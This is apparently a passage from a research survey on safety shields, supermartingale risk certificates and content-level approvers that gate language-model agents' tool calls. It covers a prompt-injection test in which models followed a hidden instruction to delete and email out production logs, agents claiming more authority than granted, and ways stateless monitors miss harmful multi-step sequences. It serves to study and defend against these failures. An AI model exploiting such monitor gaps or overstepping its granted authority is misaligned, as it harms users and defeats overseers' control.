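If each step has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, a run of 100 steps causes harm with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ray gives the corresponding formula for a fallible judge. If a share q of the proposed actions are violations and the judge misses a share β of those, a run of H steps lets at least one violation through with probability 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. Even a judge that catches nine violations out of ten leaves the same 1% risk per step if one proposal in ten is a violation.

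This formula requires independent steps. The union bound holds even when steps are dependent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. To keep the total chance of failure over 100 steps within 5%, it is therefore enough to keep each step's chance within 0.05%. If the steps are independent, this is hardly stricter than necessary, since the exact formula gives a limit of 0.051%. But if the judge's errors cluster in a few runs, the union bound can be far too strict. Ray points out that one can then set the judge's threshold by how often a whole run goes wrong, instead of dividing the 5% by the number of steps.

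Calibration of this kind works only if the recorded runs are like the runs in use, and adding a gate can make them differ. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. When a gate blocks the first action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Both systems produce the same records without a gate, so those records can't be used to estimate how often a gate would have to intervene.

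The risk budget can differ from step to step. *RECREG* (2026), a shielding method with a safe backup policy, lets the learner act at step t only if the risk of that action, followed by the backup policy, is below a budget εₜ. The total risk is then at most the sum of the budgets. Budgets of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on never add up to more than 5%, even on an endless run, but later steps soon allow almost no risk.

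Showing that a per-step risk is very small also takes a lot of data. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, look for a barrier function that passes its test for every disturbance in a random sample. By their formula, if the function has ten adjustable coefficients, about 2,600 samples are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that each step stays in the resulting set with probability at least 99%. This guarantees only a 37% probability of staying in the set for 100 steps. Raising that to 95% requires a per-step risk of about 0.05%, and about 52,000 samples.

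### A certificate that does not wear out

Adding up worst-case risks ignores the fact that a system may be in danger at some moments and far from it at others. A function of the state can take this into account. Suppose h has three properties:

- h is never negative.
- h is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From every harmless state, every permitted action leaves the expected next value of h no higher than the present value.

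Then the probability that the run reaches harm is at most h(x₀), the value of h in the starting state, however long the run lasts. A random quantity with the third property is a supermartingale, and the bound follows from Ville's inequality. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) uses it in this form.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves the inequality by stopping the run when it first reaches a harmful state, or after N steps if it has not. Since h does not rise on average, its expected value at the stopping point is at most h(x₀). That expected value is also at least the probability of harm, because h is at least 1 in the runs that reached harm and is never negative in the others. So the probability of harm within N steps is at most h(x₀). This holds for every N, and therefore for a run of any length.

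For example, suppose a robot stands n paces from the edge of a cliff. When it walks carefully, each step takes it one pace away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one pace closer with probability 1/3. Let h(n) = 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 at the edge. The expected next value is

(2/3)·(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) + (1/3)·(1/2ⁿ⁻¹) = (1/3 + 2/3)·(1/2ⁿ) = 1/2ⁿ,

so h does not rise on average. If the robot starts ten paces away, the chance that it ever falls is at most 1/1024, or about 0.1%. Adding up worst-case risks would give no useful bound, since a robot one pace from the edge falls at the next step with probability 1/3.

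The condition on h can also be used to check each step. If the robot hurries, it is equally likely to move one pace closer or one pace away, and the expected value of h after the step is 1.25 times its current value. The check therefore rejects hurrying and permits careful steps. The bound holds for any controller whose actions must pass the check, because no mixture of permitted actions can make h rise on average.

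*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes these functions as probabilistic counterparts of inductive invariants. For example, h could be 0 on a set I and 1 everywhere else. If h starts at 0 and cannot rise on average, the next state is in I with probability 1, which is the preservation condition for inductive invariants.

The starting value h(x₀) limits the risk as calculated at the start, but the risk can grow during an unlucky run. If the robot drifts to three paces from the edge, its chance of falling is 1/8. By Ville's inequality, the chance that h ever reaches a level c is at most h(x₀)/c. For a robot that starts ten paces away, the chance that h ever reaches 1/8 is therefore at most 1/128.

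### Allowing a small rise at each step

The robot's certificate works for endless runs because the robot can keep moving away from the cliff. Suppose a wall 20 paces from the edge stops it. When a robot at the wall tries to move farther away, it stays where it is, so h rises there by about 0.0000003 on average. No choice of h can fix this, because 20 unlucky steps in a row are always possible, and a robot that walks forever will eventually take them and reach the edge.

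A weaker certificate allows the expected value of h to rise by up to λ at each step. After k steps, it is then at most h(x₀) + kλ, and the same argument gives

probability of harm within k steps ≤ h(x₀) + kλ.

Wu and colleagues use this form for runs of limited length. For the robot between the cliff and the wall, the bound is about 0.4% for 10,000 steps and 32% for a million. Beyond about three million steps, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

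Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) show in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that this limitation is general. They consider systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and random disturbances that can come arbitrarily close to any value in a known closed and bounded set. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some state if and only if the safe set contains a smaller set that no disturbance can push the system out of. A probabilistic guarantee for an endless run therefore still needs an ordinary invariant set. That set could be a platform where the robot can stop walking or, for a software agent, the end of the task.

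All these bounds depend on the model's probabilities. Giacobbe and colleagues also describe a monitor that tracks h during a run and raises an alarm when h rises too much to be explained by chance.

### Why small risks can pass one by one

An exact shield permits only actions that cannot lead to unavoidable harm. The usual probabilistic shields, introduced in 2020, relax this rule by permitting, roughly, every action whose own risk is small. They compute the chance of harm if the controller takes the proposed action and then behaves as safely as possible, and they block the action if this chance is too far above the lowest achievable one.

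Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how this fails in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In an MDP, or Markov decision process, the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In one of their examples, a run has three stages, and the last has an unavoidable 10% chance of harm. In each of the first two, the controller can choose a harmless action or a risky one with a 10% chance of immediate harm. Suppose the limit for the whole run is 20%. One risky action brings the total to 19%, which is within the limit, but two bring it to 27.1%. At each stage, the shield compares 19% for the risky action with 10% for the harmless one, so if it permits the first risky action, it also permits the second.

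This shield has too little memory, because whether it should allow the second action depends on whether the controller took the first. But more memory doesn't solve the whole problem. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and avoid interfering with any safe controller.

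The proof for a limit of 50% can be explained with a coin toss, after which the controller can take either a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. A controller that takes the harmful action only after heads stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only after tails. A controller that takes it after both is certain to cause harm. Suppose the coin lands heads and the controller proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the first controller. If the shield permits the action, it must block the same action after tails, which interferes with the second. The shield observes only one outcome and has no information about what the controller would have done after the other. An exact shield avoids this problem because a limit of zero rules out the harmful action after either outcome.

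### How to restore the guarantee

One remedy is to fix in advance which risks the shield permits. For the coin toss, it could permit the harmful action after heads but never after tails. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any further controller would make it unsafe. They prove that every model has a saturated shield, and often there are many.

One method for building a safe shield starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and adds risky choices one at a time, for example from a log of earlier runs. After each addition, it computes the highest total risk that any controller could cause under the enlarged shield, and undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. The order matters because an early addition can leave too little allowed risk for a more useful one.

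The shield can also grow while the system is in use, but only between runs. If it grew after each step, it would add the harmful action for whichever side the coin showed, because permitting harm after only one side is within the limit. Each resulting shield would be safe, yet the controller would cause harm in every run.

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four small models. In one, a controller had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out, and its risk without a shield was 47.9%. With the risk limit set at 5%, a shield that tested each action's own added risk permitted every action, so the risk stayed at 47.9%. The shield built from a log reduced the risk to 5.0% and permitted 84.8% of the choices, while an exact shield permitted 77.1%. Most of the shields built from logs had nearly reached their final permissiveness after 40,000 construction steps.

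Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk budget part of the state. Along with each action, the controller assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield requires two things:

1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must be at most the current budget.
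2. Each new budget must be at least the lowest risk that any controller could achieve from that state (or a slightly higher computed bound).

In the three-stage example, the controller starts with a budget of 20%. If it takes the first risky action, there is a 10% chance of harm, which needs a budget of 100%. In the other 90% of cases, the budget can be at most 11.1%, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.111 is about 0.2. The second risky action needs 19%, so the shield blocks it. If the controller takes a harmless action first, it keeps its 20% budget and may take the risky action at the second stage.

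The budget is a supermartingale certificate. It is never negative, it is 1 in harmful states, and it does not rise on average, so the initial budget limits the total risk. The safest action always meets the requirements, so the existence condition holds. For the coin toss, the controller must divide its budget between heads and tails before the coin lands, for example 100% for heads and 0% for tails. This gives the shield the information that was missing in the impossibility proof.

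This method requires knowing the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget without a known model, but its two requirements hold only approximately. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities from samples and applies the budget rule to the worst plausible values given those samples. In experiments on three kinds of simulated task, these cautious shields met the required safety level, while shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed it when samples were few. However, with few samples the cautious shields reduced the learner's reward, and in some cases no such shield could be constructed.

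### A certificate for agents that call tools

A language model agent's state is in principle its whole transcript, and nobody knows how likely each change of state is. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of true-or-false statements chosen by an engineer, such as "the agent has permission to write" or "an irreversible call has run". Each combination of truth values is a state. Each action is a type of tool call, including any features of its arguments that affect safety, such as whether a file is in a protected directory.

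The main assumption is the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the facts and the chosen action. The agent may still use the whole transcript to choose that action. Baheri and Wei also assume that harm is permanent, that the HALT action always ends the run safely, and that the environment responds the same way to every controller. For example, a file system deletes a file whichever model issues the command.

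The probabilities come from logs. For each pair of state and action, Baheri and Wei count how often each next state followed, then consider every set of probabilities within a certain distance of the observed shares. The distance, measured by adding up the absolute differences, is

√((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)),

where n is the number of observations used, k the number of possible next states, R the number of pairs and δ the accepted chance that any of the R sets misses the truth. Take a call with two possible outcomes, and let R be 100 and δ be 5%. If all 1,000 logged uses had the good outcome, the distance is 0.129. Half of this can move from one outcome to the other, so the calculation still allows for a 6.4% chance of the bad outcome.

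Logs aren't independent samples, because earlier results affect which situations the agent reaches later. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each pair before they look at the data and use exactly the first n observations. If a pair has fewer, they allow any probabilities over its possible next states. The engineer has to supply the list of these states. Listing extra states only makes the result more cautious, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee.

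The shield lists the permitted actions in each state, always including HALT. To calculate its risk, let V₀(s) be 1 if s is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then, for k = 1, 2, … up to the maximum length of the run, calculate

Vₖ(s) = the largest value of Σ p(s′)·Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the largest value is over all permitted actions and all probabilities p that the logs leave plausible. Harmful states keep the value 1, and the state after HALT keeps the value 0. Vₖ(s) is then the highest plausible chance of harm within k more steps, with the worst controller and the worst probabilities. For two outcomes, the worst probabilities are easy to find: move as much probability as the distance allows to the more dangerous one.

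If the true probabilities are among the plausible ones, V, evaluated for the number of steps remaining, cannot rise on average under any permitted action. The recursion therefore computes a supermartingale certificate, and the initial value bounds the total risk. With confidence 1 − δ over the logs, this bound holds simultaneously for every controller behind the shield, including one that chooses its actions at random or reads the whole transcript.

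To find a shield more useful than one that permits only HALT, the algorithm starts with every action permitted and removes actions one at a time until the calculated risk is low enough. It prioritizes removals that lower the risk most without blocking actions a competent agent would often use, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. Choosing the shield from the same logs does not weaken the certificate, because the confidence statement is about the probabilities and holds for all shields at once.

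If the Markov assumption is only approximately true, small errors accumulate here too. Suppose the rest of the transcript can change the probabilities of the next state by a total of at most η. The calculated risk then rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With η = 0.02, the increase over ten steps is up to ten percentage points.

### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a 7-by-7 grid with a harmful 3-by-3 block in the middle. Moves slipped with probability 0.16, and runs lasted at most 16 steps. Without a shield, the worst controller reached the block almost every time. Given 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10%, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of 7.2%. Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, so they could also calculate the actual worst-case risk, which was 0.9%. An adversarial controller caused harm in 1.0% of 40,000 runs.

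In repeats with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk was always within both the certificate and the budget. The certificate was conservative, though. The shield in the first experiment blocked about half of the available combinations of state and action. Using all the data, instead of only the first n observations, would have reduced this to about a quarter.

The second environment was a simulated file system in which the task was to write to a production directory after getting confirmation. An agent could do harm by giving itself access before it had confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted, competent agent that did neither, so they contained no harmful runs. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs, tested each against an adversary, and averaged the results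 over 200 repetitions.

| Method | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Combinations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certify only the logging agent | 0% for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Block whatever the logs show fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The method in the first row failed because it gave events absent from the logs a probability of zero. If an action never appears in the logs for a given state, Baheri and Wei's method assumes it could have any of the listed outcomes, and blocks it if one of them could lead to harm. The logs therefore only need to cover normal operation. The engineer still needs to know about the danger to define the harmful states and list the outcomes that lead towards them.

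They then put language models behind the same shield without refitting it. The seven controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters), each model at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 times, and in 39 of those runs the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of runs ended in harm, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did. This count alone gives 95% upper confidence bounds of 2% on each controller's rate of harm and 0.29% on the average rate.

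At the less random setting, the largest model followed the hidden instruction to the point of harm in 31 of the 39 attacked runs. The shield stopped these attacks by blocking the deletion, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. For the middle-sized model, the shield raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change its permissions before asking for confirmation, but when the shield blocked the change and let it try again, it asked. At the less random setting, the smallest model began every run with the forbidden change, never completed the task and always ended in a safe stop.

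The experiment found no harm, as the theorem predicts when its assumptions are true. It shows that the shield can control models it was not built for, even when they follow malicious instructions. Because Baheri and Wei designed the environment themselves, it gives little information about whether an engineer could find the right facts for a real company's software.

Baheri and Wei also tried to use the logs to detect missing facts. For each combination of state and action, a statistical test checks whether what happened next depended on the previous state. If the facts are sufficient, it should not. With the full list of facts, the test found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations with enough data. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, it found dependence in 4 of 7.

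Finding no problems does not show that the list is complete. The test covers only situations that occur often enough in the logs, and it goes back only one state. Including the previous action would catch more kinds of dependence, but it divides the data into smaller groups. On the grid, this left no combination with enough data to test, and in the file system with the missing fact, the number of problems found fell from four to two.

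## Why approving actions by their content usually lacks an invariant

Baheri and Wei's shield relies on a list of facts that an engineer chose and that the check updates after every call. Most approval of agents' actions has no such list. Instead, a person or a language model reads the proposed action, often with part of the conversation that led to it, and judges whether it looks acceptable. This content-level approval maintains no state of its own. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask the user before they run a risky command, and both also have a mode in which a second model decides instead.

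### The argument in steps

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and later emails the summary to someone outside the company. Nobody is attacking the agent, and each action is ordinary office work. Suppose an approver judges each action by its content. The file is relevant to the task, the summary stays on the company's computer, and the email has a polite message and an attachment called "meeting notes". The approver allows all three actions, and the confidential information leaks.

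To prevent this, the approved actions would have to preserve some property of the state. The property "no confidential information has reached an outsider" is true at the start and excludes the harm, but approved actions can make it false. It still holds when the notes contain confidential figures that nobody has sent yet, and sending them in an acceptable-looking email then breaks it. The induction would work with a stronger property that also requires a label on every file derived from a confidential one, but then something has to attach the labels, and the check has to read them.

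The general argument has five steps:

1. A guarantee for the whole run needs a property that every approved action preserves. A content-level approver gives a verdict on an action, and nobody has named the property that its approvals preserve.
2. A property that excludes the harm has to mention the facts that decide it, such as how much the agent has already paid out, what the user authorised, where the data came from or which other copies of a file still exist.
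3. The approver's input often lacks these facts. If two states differ in such a fact but look the same to the approver, it has no basis for treating them differently.
4. Even if the approver is right about the effects of every action, this does not show that a safe action will remain afterwards.
5. A person or a language model may give different verdicts on the same action when nothing relevant has changed. A proof has to cover every action that the approver might allow.

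Deleting files illustrates steps 2 and 3. If a database has two backups, deleting either one frees some space, but deleting both leaves no backup. The two commands may differ only in the file name. Like any check without memory, an approver that reads only the command must either allow both deletions or permanently forbid at least one.

As an example of step 4, suppose an agent is replacing the password that a web shop uses with its payment provider. The approver lets the agent cancel the old password because the task requires it, but then refuses to let it install the new one because that would change a live system. Each decision is defensible on its own, but the shop can no longer take payments, and stopping the agent doesn't fix this. A check that met the existence condition would have refused the cancellation until the installation was certain to be allowed.

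*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for step 5. In its tests, Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and allowed 13, then 10, then 16 of them. In a proof, every action that the approver allowed at least once counts as permitted.

### Facts that the text does not contain

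In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) explain the missing facts by separating harmful content from harmful actions. Content such as disinformation is harmful whoever asked for it, while the harm of an action depends on authority and provenance. The agent oversteps its authority when auth(a), the authority that action a uses, is not contained in A, the authority the user granted. Provenance here means whether the instruction came from the user or from something the agent read. A command to delete user 7731 doesn't show what authority the user granted or where the instruction came from.

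Agents can exceed their authority without any attack. In an earlier study that Li and Zhao draw on, agents used only the authority they needed throughout the task for under 15% of ordinary requests. One reason is that broad tools often need fewer arguments. Searching a whole account, for example, can require fewer details than searching one folder. Either search may complete the task, so a reviewer who looks only for harmful requests has no reason to prefer the narrower one.

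*DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) is a set of simulated office tasks, each built in two versions. In nearly all of the tasks, the user's request and the agent's initial information are the same in both versions, but a record in the company's systems makes the request authorised in only one. For example, a new payee may have passed verification in one version and failed it in the other. A check that reads only the request must treat both versions of such a task alike, so it can be right in at most one.

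Zhao and Lin tested agents that could look up the records themselves, with no separate approver. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of task pairs. Across all models, 78.3% of the violations in unauthorised versions occurred because the agent looked at protected records too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after it had gathered enough evidence. On 12 tasks with protected records, four models had success rates between 30.6% and 86.1%. Telling them which checks to perform, without giving the results, raised each model's rate to at least 97.2%.

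Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in the approvers of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but does not say whose files. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own, but the agent proposes to delete a colleague's and the approver allows it. Of the 143 unauthorised actions the three agents proposed, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output.

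Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent was allowed to touch. When the approvers judged the same actions again, the share of unauthorised actions they allowed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the share of authorised actions they blocked fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Using a stronger model without this sentence did not reduce the share of unauthorised actions allowed by Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a final verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

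These results support Li and Zhao's diagnosis but not their strongest conclusion, that training cannot make a model's actions safe because intent and authority are absent from its input. A designer can include authority in the input, and models then use it fairly well. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs.

Models can also use provenance if they receive it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and texts, where only the source of the instruction differed. In one case it came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which had no authority to give instructions. A judge that ignores the source would rank the unauthorised case as riskier in 50% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with 7 billion scored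 96.7%. So whether an approver takes provenance into account depends on the model and has to be measured.

An approver may not apply the rule even when it is stated. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Codex's approver rated the user's authorisation as low for 76 of 84 unauthorised actions. Of these 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but allowed 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because it judged the effect small or reversible. This may be reasonable for one action, but without a running total, nothing limits how many small unauthorised changes the approver allows.

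### Sequences that step-by-step judges miss

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks. Their monitor stores the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. If the agent has read sensitive data, has used the network and takes an irreversible action, the run counts as a violation. The monitor uses statistics from earlier runs to predict whether a violation is coming.

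The table shows the results on 72 test runs, of which 38 contained a violation. The judge was Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that reads one action | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge that also reads the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Monitor with stored facts | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The comparison favours the monitor because the labels come largely from the same rules the monitor uses. Those rules do not examine an email's content, so a run counted as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive details before sending, and a judge that correctly allowed it was marked wrong.

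The monitor also receives the task's category, which is nearly enough by itself to identify violations. All 100 runs on communication tasks and 80 of the 100 on data handling counted as violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged only the runs in the first two categories would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the stored facts caused the difference in performance, though it does show that three more actions of context barely helped this judge.

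A gate with those stored facts could refuse any action that would complete the forbidden combination, as a security automaton does, without having to predict anything. No run would then count as a violation, but the gate would also refuse emails from which the agent had removed everything sensitive.

In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do scientific research and found 80 tasks in which an existing monitor had approved every tool call, although GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. In one task, the monitor approved each of the agent's three requests for information about a pathogen. A new verifier, also a language model, received all earlier calls along with the proposed one. It blocked the third request and suggested a harmless organism instead.

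The verifier caught 63 of the 80 sequences, or 78.8%. In information science, where the danger was more often a data leak, it caught 9 of 14. The sample contains only sequences that the older monitor had missed, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such sequences are. The labels are also uncertain. In an informal check by Swaminathan and colleagues, the correlation between GPT-4o's safety scores and human scores ranged from about 0.62 to 0.81 across fields. Still, the result suggests that a model can find many dangerous combinations when it has the history and is told to look for them.

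### Error rates of deployed approvers

Developers have published several measurements of automatic approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an early version on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with people, using a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of automatic approval for Codex on synthetic cases and on OpenAI's internal use.

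| Approver | Test | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | one dangerous command per session | 86.4% | not reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | the same commands | 11% | not reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, early version | 52 real overreaching actions; 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, after improvements | synthetic attacks by outside testers | 7% | not reported | Anthropic |
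| Codex | synthetic overreaching actions; requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code | ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% | Yang and colleagues |
| Codex | ambiguous requests | 93% | 10% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen Code | ambiguous requests | 80% | 31% | Yang and colleagues |

The rates in the last three rows are much higher mainly because of what the tests contain. A command that wipes a disk or sends a password to a stranger looks dangerous. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the commands look routine, and the reason not to run them is an unstated rule. A careful person with the same information would also miss many of them. The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so its figures do not show how often these products fail in normal use.

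Most of the errors that Anthropic examined in an early version of its classifier also concerned authority. The classifier usually recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### The case for a judge that reads everything

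The obvious reply to the argument is that a judge can read the whole transcript. Its memory is then the full history, the top of Fong's lattice. The transcript includes the confidential file, the summary, the email and every earlier deletion.

A judge can also apply distinctions that nobody knows how to write as a formal rule. The rule "no outside email after reading the file" blocks a message that says only "see you on Tuesday". The company cares whether the message reveals the confidential terms, and a language model can often tell. Trębacz and colleagues describe their approver as a compromise that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems.

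Formal rules also cover only the harms that someone thought of. When an engineer at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier flagged the mismatch. In another session, the classifier stopped an attempt to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers, along with deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A formal rule could have covered these actions only if a designer had anticipated them.

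The classifier's measured benefit is large, especially compared with human approval. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In the experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed constant. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and the testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose may be more careful.

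Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically approved ones involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users who choose automatic approval may do different work, but the two results are consistent. For someone who would otherwise approve everything by reflex or switch the checks off, automatic approval is probably safer.

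### History is not a maintained state

Giving the check the full history does not by itself supply an invariant. The history contains information about the agent's own actions, but the proof also needs the check to derive the right facts from it at every step.

The proof for the refund gate relies on a stored total, which a judge that reads the transcript does not have. Before each payment, the judge has to find all earlier refunds in the text and add them up. If it overlooks one refund among thirty, it may approve a payment that takes the total above 100 euros. A proof would have to show that the judge's sum is never too low, and nobody can show this for a language model. Long transcripts can make the task harder. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that some monitors do well on short sessions but little better than chance on long ones.

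The transcript may also leave out relevant facts. For example, staff can issue refunds by hand, another agent can delete the other backup, and a user can withdraw permission by phone.

The approvers deployed in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't receive the whole transcript. They receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs. Anthropic removes the outputs because hostile instructions usually enter through them, and removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot argue for its actions. Including both made the classifier less accurate on Anthropic's tests. Without them, however, if the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it.

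Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the same checking task with and without earlier outputs. A command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, and the owner appears in an earlier output. When the permitted scope was stated, the models allowed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Knowing who owns a job is of little use to an approver that does not know whose jobs the agent may cancel. When the scope was missing, adding outputs did not help overall, and the miss rate across all tasks rose slightly from 58% to 62%.

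A judge can also approve an unsafe action without making a mistake, if it is asked the wrong question. Asked whether accelerating from (6, 3) immediately crashes the cart, a perfect judge correctly says no, although a crash is then unavoidable. The judge would have to decide whether the cart could still stop after accelerating. Likewise, before allowing the web shop's agent to cancel the old password, the judge would have to work out which later steps the agent needs and whether the judge would approve them.

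To guarantee safety, the judge's approvals would have to keep the system in a controlled invariant set and always leave at least one action available, as a shield's approvals do. A guarantee for a content-level approver is therefore only as strong as the evidence that its verdicts always meet both conditions. A low error rate on a test set is evidence only that they often do.

### From an error rate to a bound

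One could instead accept occasional errors and ask for a bound on their probability. Ray tested how well current judges support such a bound. Twenty-three judges rated the risk of 132 instructions, 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attackers' goals, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The judges' chances of rating a random attacker's goal as riskier than a random legitimate task ranged from 66% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. They saw only the instructions, not the history of a run, so a judge with more context might do better.

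A standard method turns such ratings into a blocking threshold. With n known violations and a tolerated miss rate τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest risk rating among the violations, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down. The gate blocks everything rated at or above the threshold. If k is 0, the known violations are not enough to support a threshold, and the gate blocks everything.

At a target of 5%, the method allowed nothing for any of the 23 judges. Ray used half of the violations, 17 or 18, to set the threshold. The method needs at least 19 to allow anything at this target, because the number of violations plus one, multiplied by 0.05, must be at least 1. Dividing a 5% risk evenly over a run of 100 steps lowers the target to 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 violations.

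More data would solve this problem, but the judges would still have difficulty telling violations from legitimate tasks. When the target was to miss at most 10% of violations, a gate based on Google's Gemma-2-9B model missed 1% but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. When the target was 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the statistical upper limit on that rate was 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that the gate met its target.

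Blocking can also change what the agent proposes next, which would undermine the bound. Ray tested this by running an agent with and without a gate. Over 949 runs, a gate with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It did so by blocking 78% of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of 560 runs, the gate blocked 85% of calls, although no attack succeeded without it.

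Ray then compared 389 matched pairs of runs. In 34 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. For a gate that blocked less, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can lead the agent into a different violation. Chance may explain some of these differences, because attacks on the ungated agent succeeded in 45 of the 389 cases the first time it ran them and in 38 the second time.

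Deployed agents also change course when an approver stops them. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds another acceptable way to continue after more than half of the denials it receives. The designers want this, but an error rate measured on a fixed list of actions may therefore not apply to what the agent tries next. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their approvers give no guarantee, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

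### When approving by content is enough

Content-level approval protects a whole run when all the harm lies in single outputs. Suppose a system publishes captions for photographs, and the only requirement is that no caption is abusive. Let I be the property "no caption published so far is abusive". I is true before the first caption, and every approval preserves it if the judge approves only non-abusive captions. I excludes the harm directly, and publishing nothing is always possible and harmless. All four conditions therefore hold, and the judge needs no memory, because the rule has the form "every action belongs to A".

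The judge still has to be right about every caption. If it misses one in a thousand, the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of captions, but earlier approvals do not make a later caption more dangerous.

Fewer harms fit this pattern than one might expect. Whether a text leaks a secret, which Li and Zhao count among the harms of content, depends on who receives it. Anthropic makes this point about code, which an agent may routinely send to a team's private repository but should not send to a public one. A judge therefore needs to see at least the destination as well as the text.

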